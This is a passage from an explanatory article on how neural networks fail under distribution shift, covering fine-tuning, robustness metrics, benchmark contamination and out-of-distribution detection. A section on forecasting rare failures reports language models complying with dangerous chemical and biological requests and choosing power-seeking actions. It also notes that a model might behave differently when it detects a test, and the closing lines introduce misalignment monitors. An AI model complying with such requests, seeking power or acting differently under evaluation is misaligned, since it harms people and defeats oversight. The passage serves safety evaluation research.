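For example, suppose a pre-trained network turns an input (x₁, x₂) into one number, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A new output layer multiplies h by a weight v, which starts at 3. The correct output is always x₁ + x₂, so v should be 1. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), for which the correct output is 1.

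If the developer trains only v, it falls to 1 and the network is right on every input. If the developer trains all the weights, v and b₁ change together until their product is 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² at its initial value of 9 − 1 = 8, so training ends with v = 2.85 and b₁ = 0.35. b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero throughout the fine-tuning data. The network fits those data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 2.85 instead of 1.

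The distortion occurs because the new output layer starts out wrong, and the features change to compensate for its errors. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the output layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v is already 1 when the second stage begins, so there is no error to distort b₁. Averaged across ten datasets with distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate than training only the output layer by about two percentage points on familiar data, but less accurate by about seven points on shifted data. The two-stage method was more accurate than full fine-tuning by about one point on familiar data and ten points on shifted data.

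Developers can also limit the damage from fine-tuning by changing the network less. They can update only some layers, train a small set of added parameters while freezing the original ones, or average the network's parameters from before and after fine-tuning. Mixing examples from the broader pre-training data into the fine-tuning data helps preserve features that the new task doesn't use. All of these methods are useful only if the pre-trained features are worth preserving, because they also preserve any shortcuts those features encode.

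Full fine-tuning can still work well when the new data are varied, as it did in the robot experiments with 32 environments. In the two-number example, adding the input (0, 1) to the fine-tuning data would also prevent the error.

### Whether to keep redundant features

Once a network has one feature that predicts the training labels, learning a second one hardly reduces the training loss, but the second becomes valuable if the first fails. Suppose ear shape, snout length and fur pattern each identify the animal perfectly in training, and each has an independent 30% chance of becoming misleading in a new setting. A representation with only one of them has a 70% chance of remaining useful. With all three, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. There is reason to keep all three because nobody knows in advance which will fail.

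Most of that benefit requires labelled examples from the new setting to identify which features still work. A fixed output layer that takes a majority vote is right only if at least two features still work, which has a probability of 78.4%.

In *Learning Useful Representations for Shifting Tasks and Distributions* (2023), Zhang and Bottou trained several networks on the same data from different random starting values, then concatenated their representations to get a richer one. The networks performed similarly on the original task, but on new distributions the combined representation often did substantially better than a single network of the same total size. This suggests that separate training runs had kept different features.

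One objection to representations that keep more features is that they also keep more shortcuts. A developer who retrains a classifier on cats and dogs balanced across backgrounds may overlook that most of the dogs wear collars. The classifier will then rely on collars if the representation includes them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that methods that suppressed one shortcut in image classifiers often increased reliance on another.

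Some features also match the labels by chance. If a representation has 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features and the developer retrains the output layer on ten photographs, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about ten of them will. With 20 photographs, the expected number falls to about 0.01.

The objection applies more strongly to an output layer that uses every feature than to a representation that contains them. In the census experiment, all the classifiers could choose from the same columns, but the one that used nearly all of them lost far more accuracy in Texas than the sparser ones. Developers may therefore keep much of the benefit of redundancy by combining a broad representation with a penalty on the number of features the output layer uses, if they have enough data to select the right ones.

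### Recognising objects by shape

An object's overall shape is an obvious feature to keep, since it often remains visible in fog or at dusk when surface details disappear. In a September 2026 paper in *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared human observers with more than 200 networks of varied design and training. According to the German dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, while others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the picture with many small objects, which preserved the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

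No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Networks trained on images and text together were closer to human accuracy overall, but lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it alone.

In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail.

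A network could represent the cat's shape and still classify the image by the crosses. The silhouettes are better evidence of weak shape recognition because they contain no competing texture. But a network could also misclassify a silhouette even if an earlier layer represented its shape. Uselis and Oh's gain of about two points on silhouettes suggests that earlier layers contain a little more usable shape information, at least for linear classifiers trained on ordinary pictures.

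Many earlier studies measured shape bias, a network's preference for shape over texture. They showed a network pictures such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin, and calculated what share of its shape or texture answers matched the shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks answered by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, so their shape bias was 35/62, or 56%. This figure leaves out the 38% of trials in which they gave neither answer. People classified 87% of the pictures correctly by shape. The tests differed because people were told which feature to use, but their accuracy on shape alone was still higher than the networks' combined 62% on shape and texture.

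Researchers disagree about whether better training data can close the gap. Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, used local edges but showed no sign of representing how those edges fit together. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that the design of purely feed-forward convolutional networks causes the gap and that more data won't close it.

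Larger datasets seem to help across a wider range of designs. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 people with 1,038 models on recognising objects from 12 categories, with the outlines broken into fragments. Models began to approach human performance only with about five billion training examples. People recognised objects more easily when the fragments followed the direction of the outline, and this preference also grew in models as their training sets got larger. Models that shared the preference did better, and training models to join up contours gave them a high shape bias.

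The form of the training data may matter more than its quantity. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained models on images that imitated the development of human sight from infancy, when vision is blurred and fine textures are hard to see. The models reached a shape bias close to that of people after training on at most 1.5 million images. This is evidence that training data can change how much a network relies on shape, but a strong shape bias doesn't guarantee human-level accuracy on silhouettes.

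The gap between people and networks also depends on the test. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and captions, matched or exceeded human accuracy. A network can do as well as people on one set of pictures while relying on features that fail on another. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers found that people are selective too, favouring shape and ignoring other features that predicted the category perfectly, so using every predictive feature isn't what makes human vision robust.

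## Measuring failure on new inputs

To test how well a network handles new inputs, a developer has to choose a test and a measure, and either choice can change which of two networks looks better. Some measures also don't show whether a network did worse because it can't handle the new domain or because the new images are harder.

### Accuracy drops, groups and confidence

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on ordinary held-out examples minus accuracy on a domain missing from training. If a classifier trained only on day photographs correctly labels 90% of held-out day photographs and 70% of night photographs, its accuracy drop is 20 percentage points.

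Part of this drop may be unrelated to training coverage. Night photographs often show less detail, so even a classifier trained on them might not reach 90%. A change in how common each class is can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of healthy patients and 70% of sick ones. Its overall accuracy is 92.5% where a tenth of patients are sick and 82.5% where half are, although its accuracy within each group is the same.

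An average can also hide a group on which the system nearly always fails. Worst-group accuracy, which Uselis and Oh used for birds on land and water, reveals such failures only for groups that developers have already listed. This measure is also noisy, because the lowest of several estimates is usually low partly by chance. If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of ten groups and developers test it on 50 examples per group, the lowest result will average about 83%.

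Errors do less harm if the system's confidence falls along with its accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and 400 with 70% confidence. By day, 570 and 280 of them are right, so the ECE is 0. At night its confidence stays the same, but only 420 and 200 are right. The gaps are 25 and 20 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 20 = 23 points. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration got worse as shifts became stronger, and that good calibration on ordinary data was a poor guide to calibration on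 shifted data.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a classifier always reports 80% confidence but correctly classifies all daytime photographs and only 60% of nighttime ones. Its ECE is 0 on an equal mixture of the two, but on nighttime photographs alone it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

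### Effective robustness

A model may do well on shifted data simply because it is better at the task in general. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) tested many models on several shifts, including new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, satellite images and wildlife photographs. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data, using axes that stretch the regions near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, even for models with different designs and amounts of training data.

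Researchers use such a line to define effective robustness. They fit it to a set of baseline models, for instance as

logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)),

where x is ordinary accuracy and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The effective robustness of a model is then

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

The table shows three hypothetical models, with a = 1 and b = −1.

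| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 59.5% | +10.5 points |
| B | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 76.8% | −1.8 points |
| C | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 46.2% | +8.8 points |

Models B and C have the same drop, but only C does better than the line predicts. Someone whose users send only shifted pictures should still choose B, which is the most accurate on those pictures. Effective robustness is more useful for research because it helps show whether a new training method did more than improve accuracy in general.

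Effective robustness depends on which models define the trend line and which data count as ordinary. ImageNet's test photographs are ordinary for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which trained on web images. Those images included sketches, so CLIP's high effective robustness on sketches partly reflected domain contamination.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy much less well for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues (2022) later found real datasets on which the two were sometimes inversely correlated, so choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy could mean choosing a worse one for the shifted data. The census classifiers are another exception, since some that were equally accurate in California differed widely in accuracy in Texas. These exceptions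 probably occur because the models rely on different features, which work equally well on ordinary data but differ in how well they work on shifted data.

### Predicting failure from the training distribution

When ordinary accuracy is a poor guide, developers need another warning sign, preferably one that requires no data from the new distribution. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* looks for one in the geometry of a network's representations of its training data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) describe experiments of this kind in which "out of distribution" means new classes of object. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, froze them, and fitted linear probes to distinguish the classes of another dataset, usually CIFAR-100. The probe's accuracy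 measures how much useful information about the new classes the representation has kept.

For each network design and training algorithm, the experiment used four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starting points. All the networks were more than 99% accurate on their training images and 88–95% accurate on CIFAR-10's test images. Their accuracy on the new classes varied much more.

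The indicators describe the cloud of points that images of one class form in the network's last representation. A common estimate of a cloud's dimension is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Variances of 4, 4 and 4 give a ratio of 144/48 = 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Chou and colleagues mainly use a related measure, the effective dimension D, which gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. A second indicator, the effective utility Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses the clouds too much.

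Both appear in a formula for how easily a linear classifier can separate the training classes:

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

Here P is the number of classes and R measures how far each cloud spreads relative to its centre. N is the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection keeps the clouds linearly separable at least half the time. With P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 5 lowers N from about 11 to 5.6. Like neural collapse, compression makes the training classes easier to separate but leaves little information for distinguishing, say, one breed of dog from another.

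The results fit this explanation. Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility usually did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues give these correlations with accuracy on the new classes:

| Network design | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

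Chou and colleagues then examined publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. Each design came in an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 designs, they list which version had the more favourable geometry and how both performed on nine other datasets, such as flowers, cars and skin images. Choosing by geometry would have picked the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), compared with only 40 when choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

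These comparisons are not fully independent, because eight of the 14 designs belong to the RegNet family. The predictions were right 81% of the time on RegNets, but in only 12 of 27 comparisons on three vision transformers.

The indicators are useful only for comparing trained networks with similar ordinary accuracy, because networks with random weights have a very high dimension but generalise badly. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, where the classes stay the same. The indicators may help a developer choose a network to reuse for a new task, but they can't identify the inputs on which the network will fail.

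### Tests that lose their novelty

A test set can stop being new when networks are trained on broader data. ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. These corruptions were unfamiliar to networks trained on clean ImageNet pictures, but web collections contain many blurred and badly compressed images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a web collection, by searching for the names of the corruptions.

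The researchers therefore designed six distortions that should be very rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as birds, boats and chairs, which gave more than 130,000 test images. The table shows the accuracy of a large vision transformer before and after they fine-tuned it on other photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Before | After |
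|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent line segments replace local detail | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares differ sharply in brightness | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover the object | 64.4% | 89.8% |
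| Stickers | Patches from other images cover the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The network's accuracy fell by 75.2 points on Stickers, from 99.8% on the undistorted photographs. Training on the distortions recovered 42.8 of these points. The other 32.4 may reflect parts of the object that the stickers hid completely, and it would be a mistake to count them as a failure to generalise. Once a model has been trained on the test's distortions, the test no longer measures its performance on new inputs.

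Limited evidence suggests that LAION-C is new to web-trained models. Models performed worse on it than on ImageNet-C, but the researchers had deliberately made it hard. They also measured how far each test set was from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of representations. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Because the representations came from a CLIP network, it could miss differences that CLIP doesn't encode.

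Li and colleagues compared 58 models with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, a person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The best model far outperformed the best person on Stickers, Geometric shapes and Luminance checkerboard. The two were close on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical lines.

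The models reached this accuracy in a different way from people. Li and colleagues measured how often models and people were right or wrong on the same images, using

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree in this way on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use cues such as background pixels, which might explain how the models outperform people when stickers cover the object. In the *iScience* experiments on silhouettes, which lacked such cues, people did better than the networks.

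If the distortions are as rare in LAION as they seem, training on a broad range of other images was enough for human-level accuracy on some new kinds of images. Li and colleagues did not vary the training data, so they can't show which part of it was responsible for that accuracy.

### ARC-AGI-3

Every task in the ARC-AGI tests is meant to be new to the solver. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. The organisers keep the official test puzzles private, so models can't memorise the answers.

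*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how such a test can lose its novelty even if no puzzle leaks. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, most private ones will resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes this happened to the first two versions of its test, intentionally or not. It cites as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard numbering of colours while reasoning about a puzzle, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. On the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a best score of 3.0% in May 2025, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

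The third version consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. A model receives no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also gave the 110 private games different mechanics from the 25 public ones.

If a person takes h actions to solve a level and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap. With h = 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that solves only the first level, and does so as efficiently as a person, scores 1/15, or 6.7%, for the game. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 1.7%. A model with a score below 1% may therefore have solved several early levels slowly.

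Ten people tried each game, and the designers included it only if at least two of them finished it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all.

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The table takes its launch score from *ARC-AGI-3* and its later scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

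| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

For November, ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, but doesn't state which setup produced these scores.

Part of the shortfall on the standard setup came from the setup itself, which keeps only the notes a model writes down from one turn to the next. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra keep its hidden reasoning and compress long histories, the model's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6. A low score on new tasks can therefore come from the way the test connects to the model, even if the model has learned what it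 needs.

The rise shows that models can now solve games whose particular rules were probably absent from their training data. They didn't do it by trying moves at random, since GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The result doesn't show how much training coverage it required. Between March and November, developers may have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize tries to keep systems prepared for the test off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. To find out whether such training explains the result, a developer would have to train a model without similar games and compare it with the original, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for CLIP and renditions.

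Games also let a model collect some of the missing data itself. A wrong move only reduces efficiency, and the next frame shows its effect. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Success on them is weak evidence that a model will succeed at tasks where feedback is slow or a first mistake has serious consequences.

### Estimating rare failures from small tests

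A test set may be too small to reveal rare failures, even if it contains the right kinds of input. If a system passes 1,000 random tests, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a system with that rate passes all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model samples its answers, so it may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. Two queries can both produce refusals in a test even if the elicitation probability is one in a hundred for the first and one in a billion for the second.

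Let Q(n) be the level of elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. In the hypothetical example below, that factor is one half.

| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
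| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

To make a forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ roughly follows a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

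They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

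Risk can also build up when no single query is especially dangerous. With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice, with an average error of 0.05. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most. Answers to such questions may also differ from what a model does in open-ended work.

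The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new applications. A model that detects a test and behaves differently in it would also make the forecast unreliable.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a separate cluster of failures. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a rare language in which the model always complies with harmful requests. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the highest scores among the other queries can't be used to detect them. Jones and colleagues' method can extrapolate a trend that already appears in the test, but the test still has to include the kinds of query that cause failures.

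### Testing at the place of use

A system also needs testing where people will use it. For example, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

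The first figure was high partly because the data mixed two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A rule based only on an X-ray's source would have reached an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture, and networks could identify the source almost perfectly. This shortcut is useless at a third hospital. A random held-out sample couldn't reveal the problem because it contained the same mixture.

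Widely used systems can fail in the same way. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 admissions to a Michigan hospital. The developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all admissions. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but a hospital needs to know how the model performs under the definition its doctors use.

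A local test can require many admissions when the condition is rare. About 7% of the Michigan admissions involved sepsis, so a hospital with the same rate would need roughly 1,400 admissions to observe 100 cases. Even then, it could estimate the share of sepsis patients the model detects only to within about nine percentage points. A larger test would still describe one hospital during one period, and a new scanner or a change in the hospital's patients can make the result out of date.

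## Recognising unfamiliar inputs while a system runs

No test before release can include every scanner a hospital will buy or every request users will type. Developers can instead have the running system check how unfamiliar each input is. If an input is too unfamiliar, the system abstains, asks for help or defers to a person. For example, an X-ray network could read scans from familiar machines itself and send the rest to a radiologist. The training data then don't have to include scans from a new machine, but the system has to recognise that the machine's scans are unfamiliar.

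An OOD detector gives each input x a score S(x) for how unfamiliar it is, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Developers describe its performance with two rates. Recall is the share of inputs needing an alarm that raise one, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other inputs that raise one. If a detector flags 150 of 200 scans from a new machine and 100 of 5,000 familiar scans, its recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. The AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study, doesn't depend on a threshold. Here it is the probability that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

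### Four ways to score an input

The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives its most likely label. The score is 1 − max p(y | x), so a photograph that the classifier labels "cat" with 97% confidence scores 0.03.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that softmax confidence can be high even for inputs far from the training data. As an input moves far from the data in a straight line, a ReLU network's outputs change linearly, so the gap between the scores of two classes usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, 4 gives 98%, and 8 gives 99.97%. Pixel values have limits, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far away. For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues developed a training method that lowered confidence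 far from the data with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

For text, a detector can use the perplexity of a language model trained on ordinary conversations. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens, a few strange ones may hardly change it. Suppose a conversation of 200 tokens has a perplexity of 5. If five of the tokens each had a probability of one in a thousand instead, the perplexity would rise to just 5.7.

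Developers can also train several networks from different random starting values, called an ensemble, and measure how much their answers differ. This fails when all the networks have learned the same shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that ensembles often improve calibration under moderate shifts but can still be confidently wrong under severe ones. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, more training data can even weaken the disagreement, because with enough familiar data the range of plausible parameter settings shrinks until the networks no longer differ, although unfamiliar inputs still exist.

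The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's representation h lies from the training examples:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Here μ is the average representation of the training examples, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (4, 0) is then at a distance of 4/2 = 2, while (0, 2) is at a distance of 2/0.5 = 4. The second point is closer to the average in ordinary distance but more unusual, because the second number is rarely that far from 0.

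For classifiers, developers often compute a separate average for each class and use the distance to the nearest one. This fails if the network never learned what makes the new inputs different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and shown dogs. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

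### Networks that were certain and wrong about life

Space missions may one day use neural networks to search for life in samples unlike anything on Earth. Gupta and Adami (2026) tested the idea in *Can AI Detect Life?* on digital organisms from Avida, a platform for studying evolution in a computer. Each organism was a program of nine instructions from a set of 26. An earlier exhaustive search had found that only 36,171 of the 5.43 trillion possible programs can replicate.

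The researchers trained a network on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators. On held-out programs, half of them replicators, the network was 99.97% accurate, with two errors in 7,236. They then searched for programs that the network would rate as likely replicators. All 1,560 searches found programs that it rated with practically 100% confidence, but none of these programs could replicate. Most of the other kinds of classifier they tried were almost as easy to fool.

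These programs were all inside the support of the training distribution, because the non-replicators in training were a random sample of all non-replicators. They were unfamiliar only in that programs like them were rare in training. Most of the searches ended only three or four instructions away from a real replicator, and a sample of about 29,000 from more than five trillion contains hardly any programs that resemble replicators so closely.

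The searches also looked for the worst cases by selecting programs to maximise the network's confidence, and nobody would select Martian samples that way. When the researchers changed programs at random instead, the highest confidence in each run averaged only 19–29%. However, Universe Today quotes Adami as saying that the chance of encountering a misleading sequence is substantial because there are so many of them.

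The ordinary test gives some support to this concern. The network misclassified two of 3,618 random non-replicators, or about 0.06%. At that rate, it would wrongly identify about three billion of all possible programs as alive, compared with 36,171 real replicators, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only two errors. Gupta and Adami say their study can only suggest a weakness in such systems, because real missions would analyse chemical measurements rather than sequences of instructions.

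### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A common objection to OOD detectors is that they are designed to measure unfamiliarity, while users need to know whether an answer is wrong. Guérin and colleagues used photographs with doubled brightness, on which accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 93.7% on the originals. If a system received equal numbers of both, a perfect OOD detector would reject every brightened photograph and no others. It would discard about four right answers for every wrong one and still miss about a quarter of all the errors.

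Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained only new classes, so the classifier got every image in them wrong. In at least half the cases with these sets, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. The detector missed more when the unfamiliar images showed familiar classes under changed conditions.

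Existing detectors may not measure unfamiliarity well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that a classifier's confidence reflects uncertainty about which known label fits. A familiar photograph containing several objects can therefore produce low confidence, while an unfamiliar striped texture can produce as much confidence as an ordinary picture. Across 14 image networks, confidence-based detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at a false-positive rate of 5%.

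One possible remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but examples of that class have the same coverage problem as other training data. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of outliers. In their test, this improved the detection of most kinds of new classes, but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes by over 10%.

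Guérin and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing to judge the same detectors by how many wrong answers they catch. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly criticises researchers who say their detectors are meant to catch a classifier's failures but test them only on detecting shifts. The choice of test matters because methods designed for OOD detection generally do worse at predicting failures, as *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, since a running system receives both.

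A detector that is poor at recognising shifts can still help somewhat to catch errors. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, after removing groups such as nitrides or cubic crystals from training. The best detector had an average AUROC of only 0.531. But in 111 of 264 settings, the networks were no less accurate on the removed group than on familiar materials, so there was often no increase in error to detect. Abstaining on the materials with the highest detector scores avoided large errors somewhat more often than abstaining at random, closing 14–37% of the gap between random abstention and a perfect choice of which predictions to withhold.

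A more direct approach is to estimate the error itself. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) does this for a model that simulates a magnetised fluid and can run forwards and backwards in time. The mismatch after a round trip predicts the model's error, so the system can defer when the mismatch is large. The mismatch also flagged a kind of flow that was absent from training, especially in the first steps of the simulation, but the researchers tested only one such flow.

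Most classifiers can't be run backwards to check whether an input is unfamiliar, and their confidence is a poor substitute for that check. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate and abstains on the tenth of inputs where it is least confident. If half of its answers on those inputs would have been wrong, its accuracy on the rest rises to 83.3%. If only a fifth would have been wrong, its accuracy stays at 80%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that, for models that interpret satellite images, the benefit of abstaining on the least confident 10% shrank to zero as the distribution shift became stronger, and became negative for the most overconfident models. In medical survival prediction, *CURE-OOD* (2026) found that detectors sometimes gave familiar cases higher unfamiliarity scores than unfamiliar ones.

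### The MOOD benchmark for language models

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors help catch misconduct by language models. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. It concerns guard models, which are classifiers that label a conversation with an AI system as safe or unsafe.

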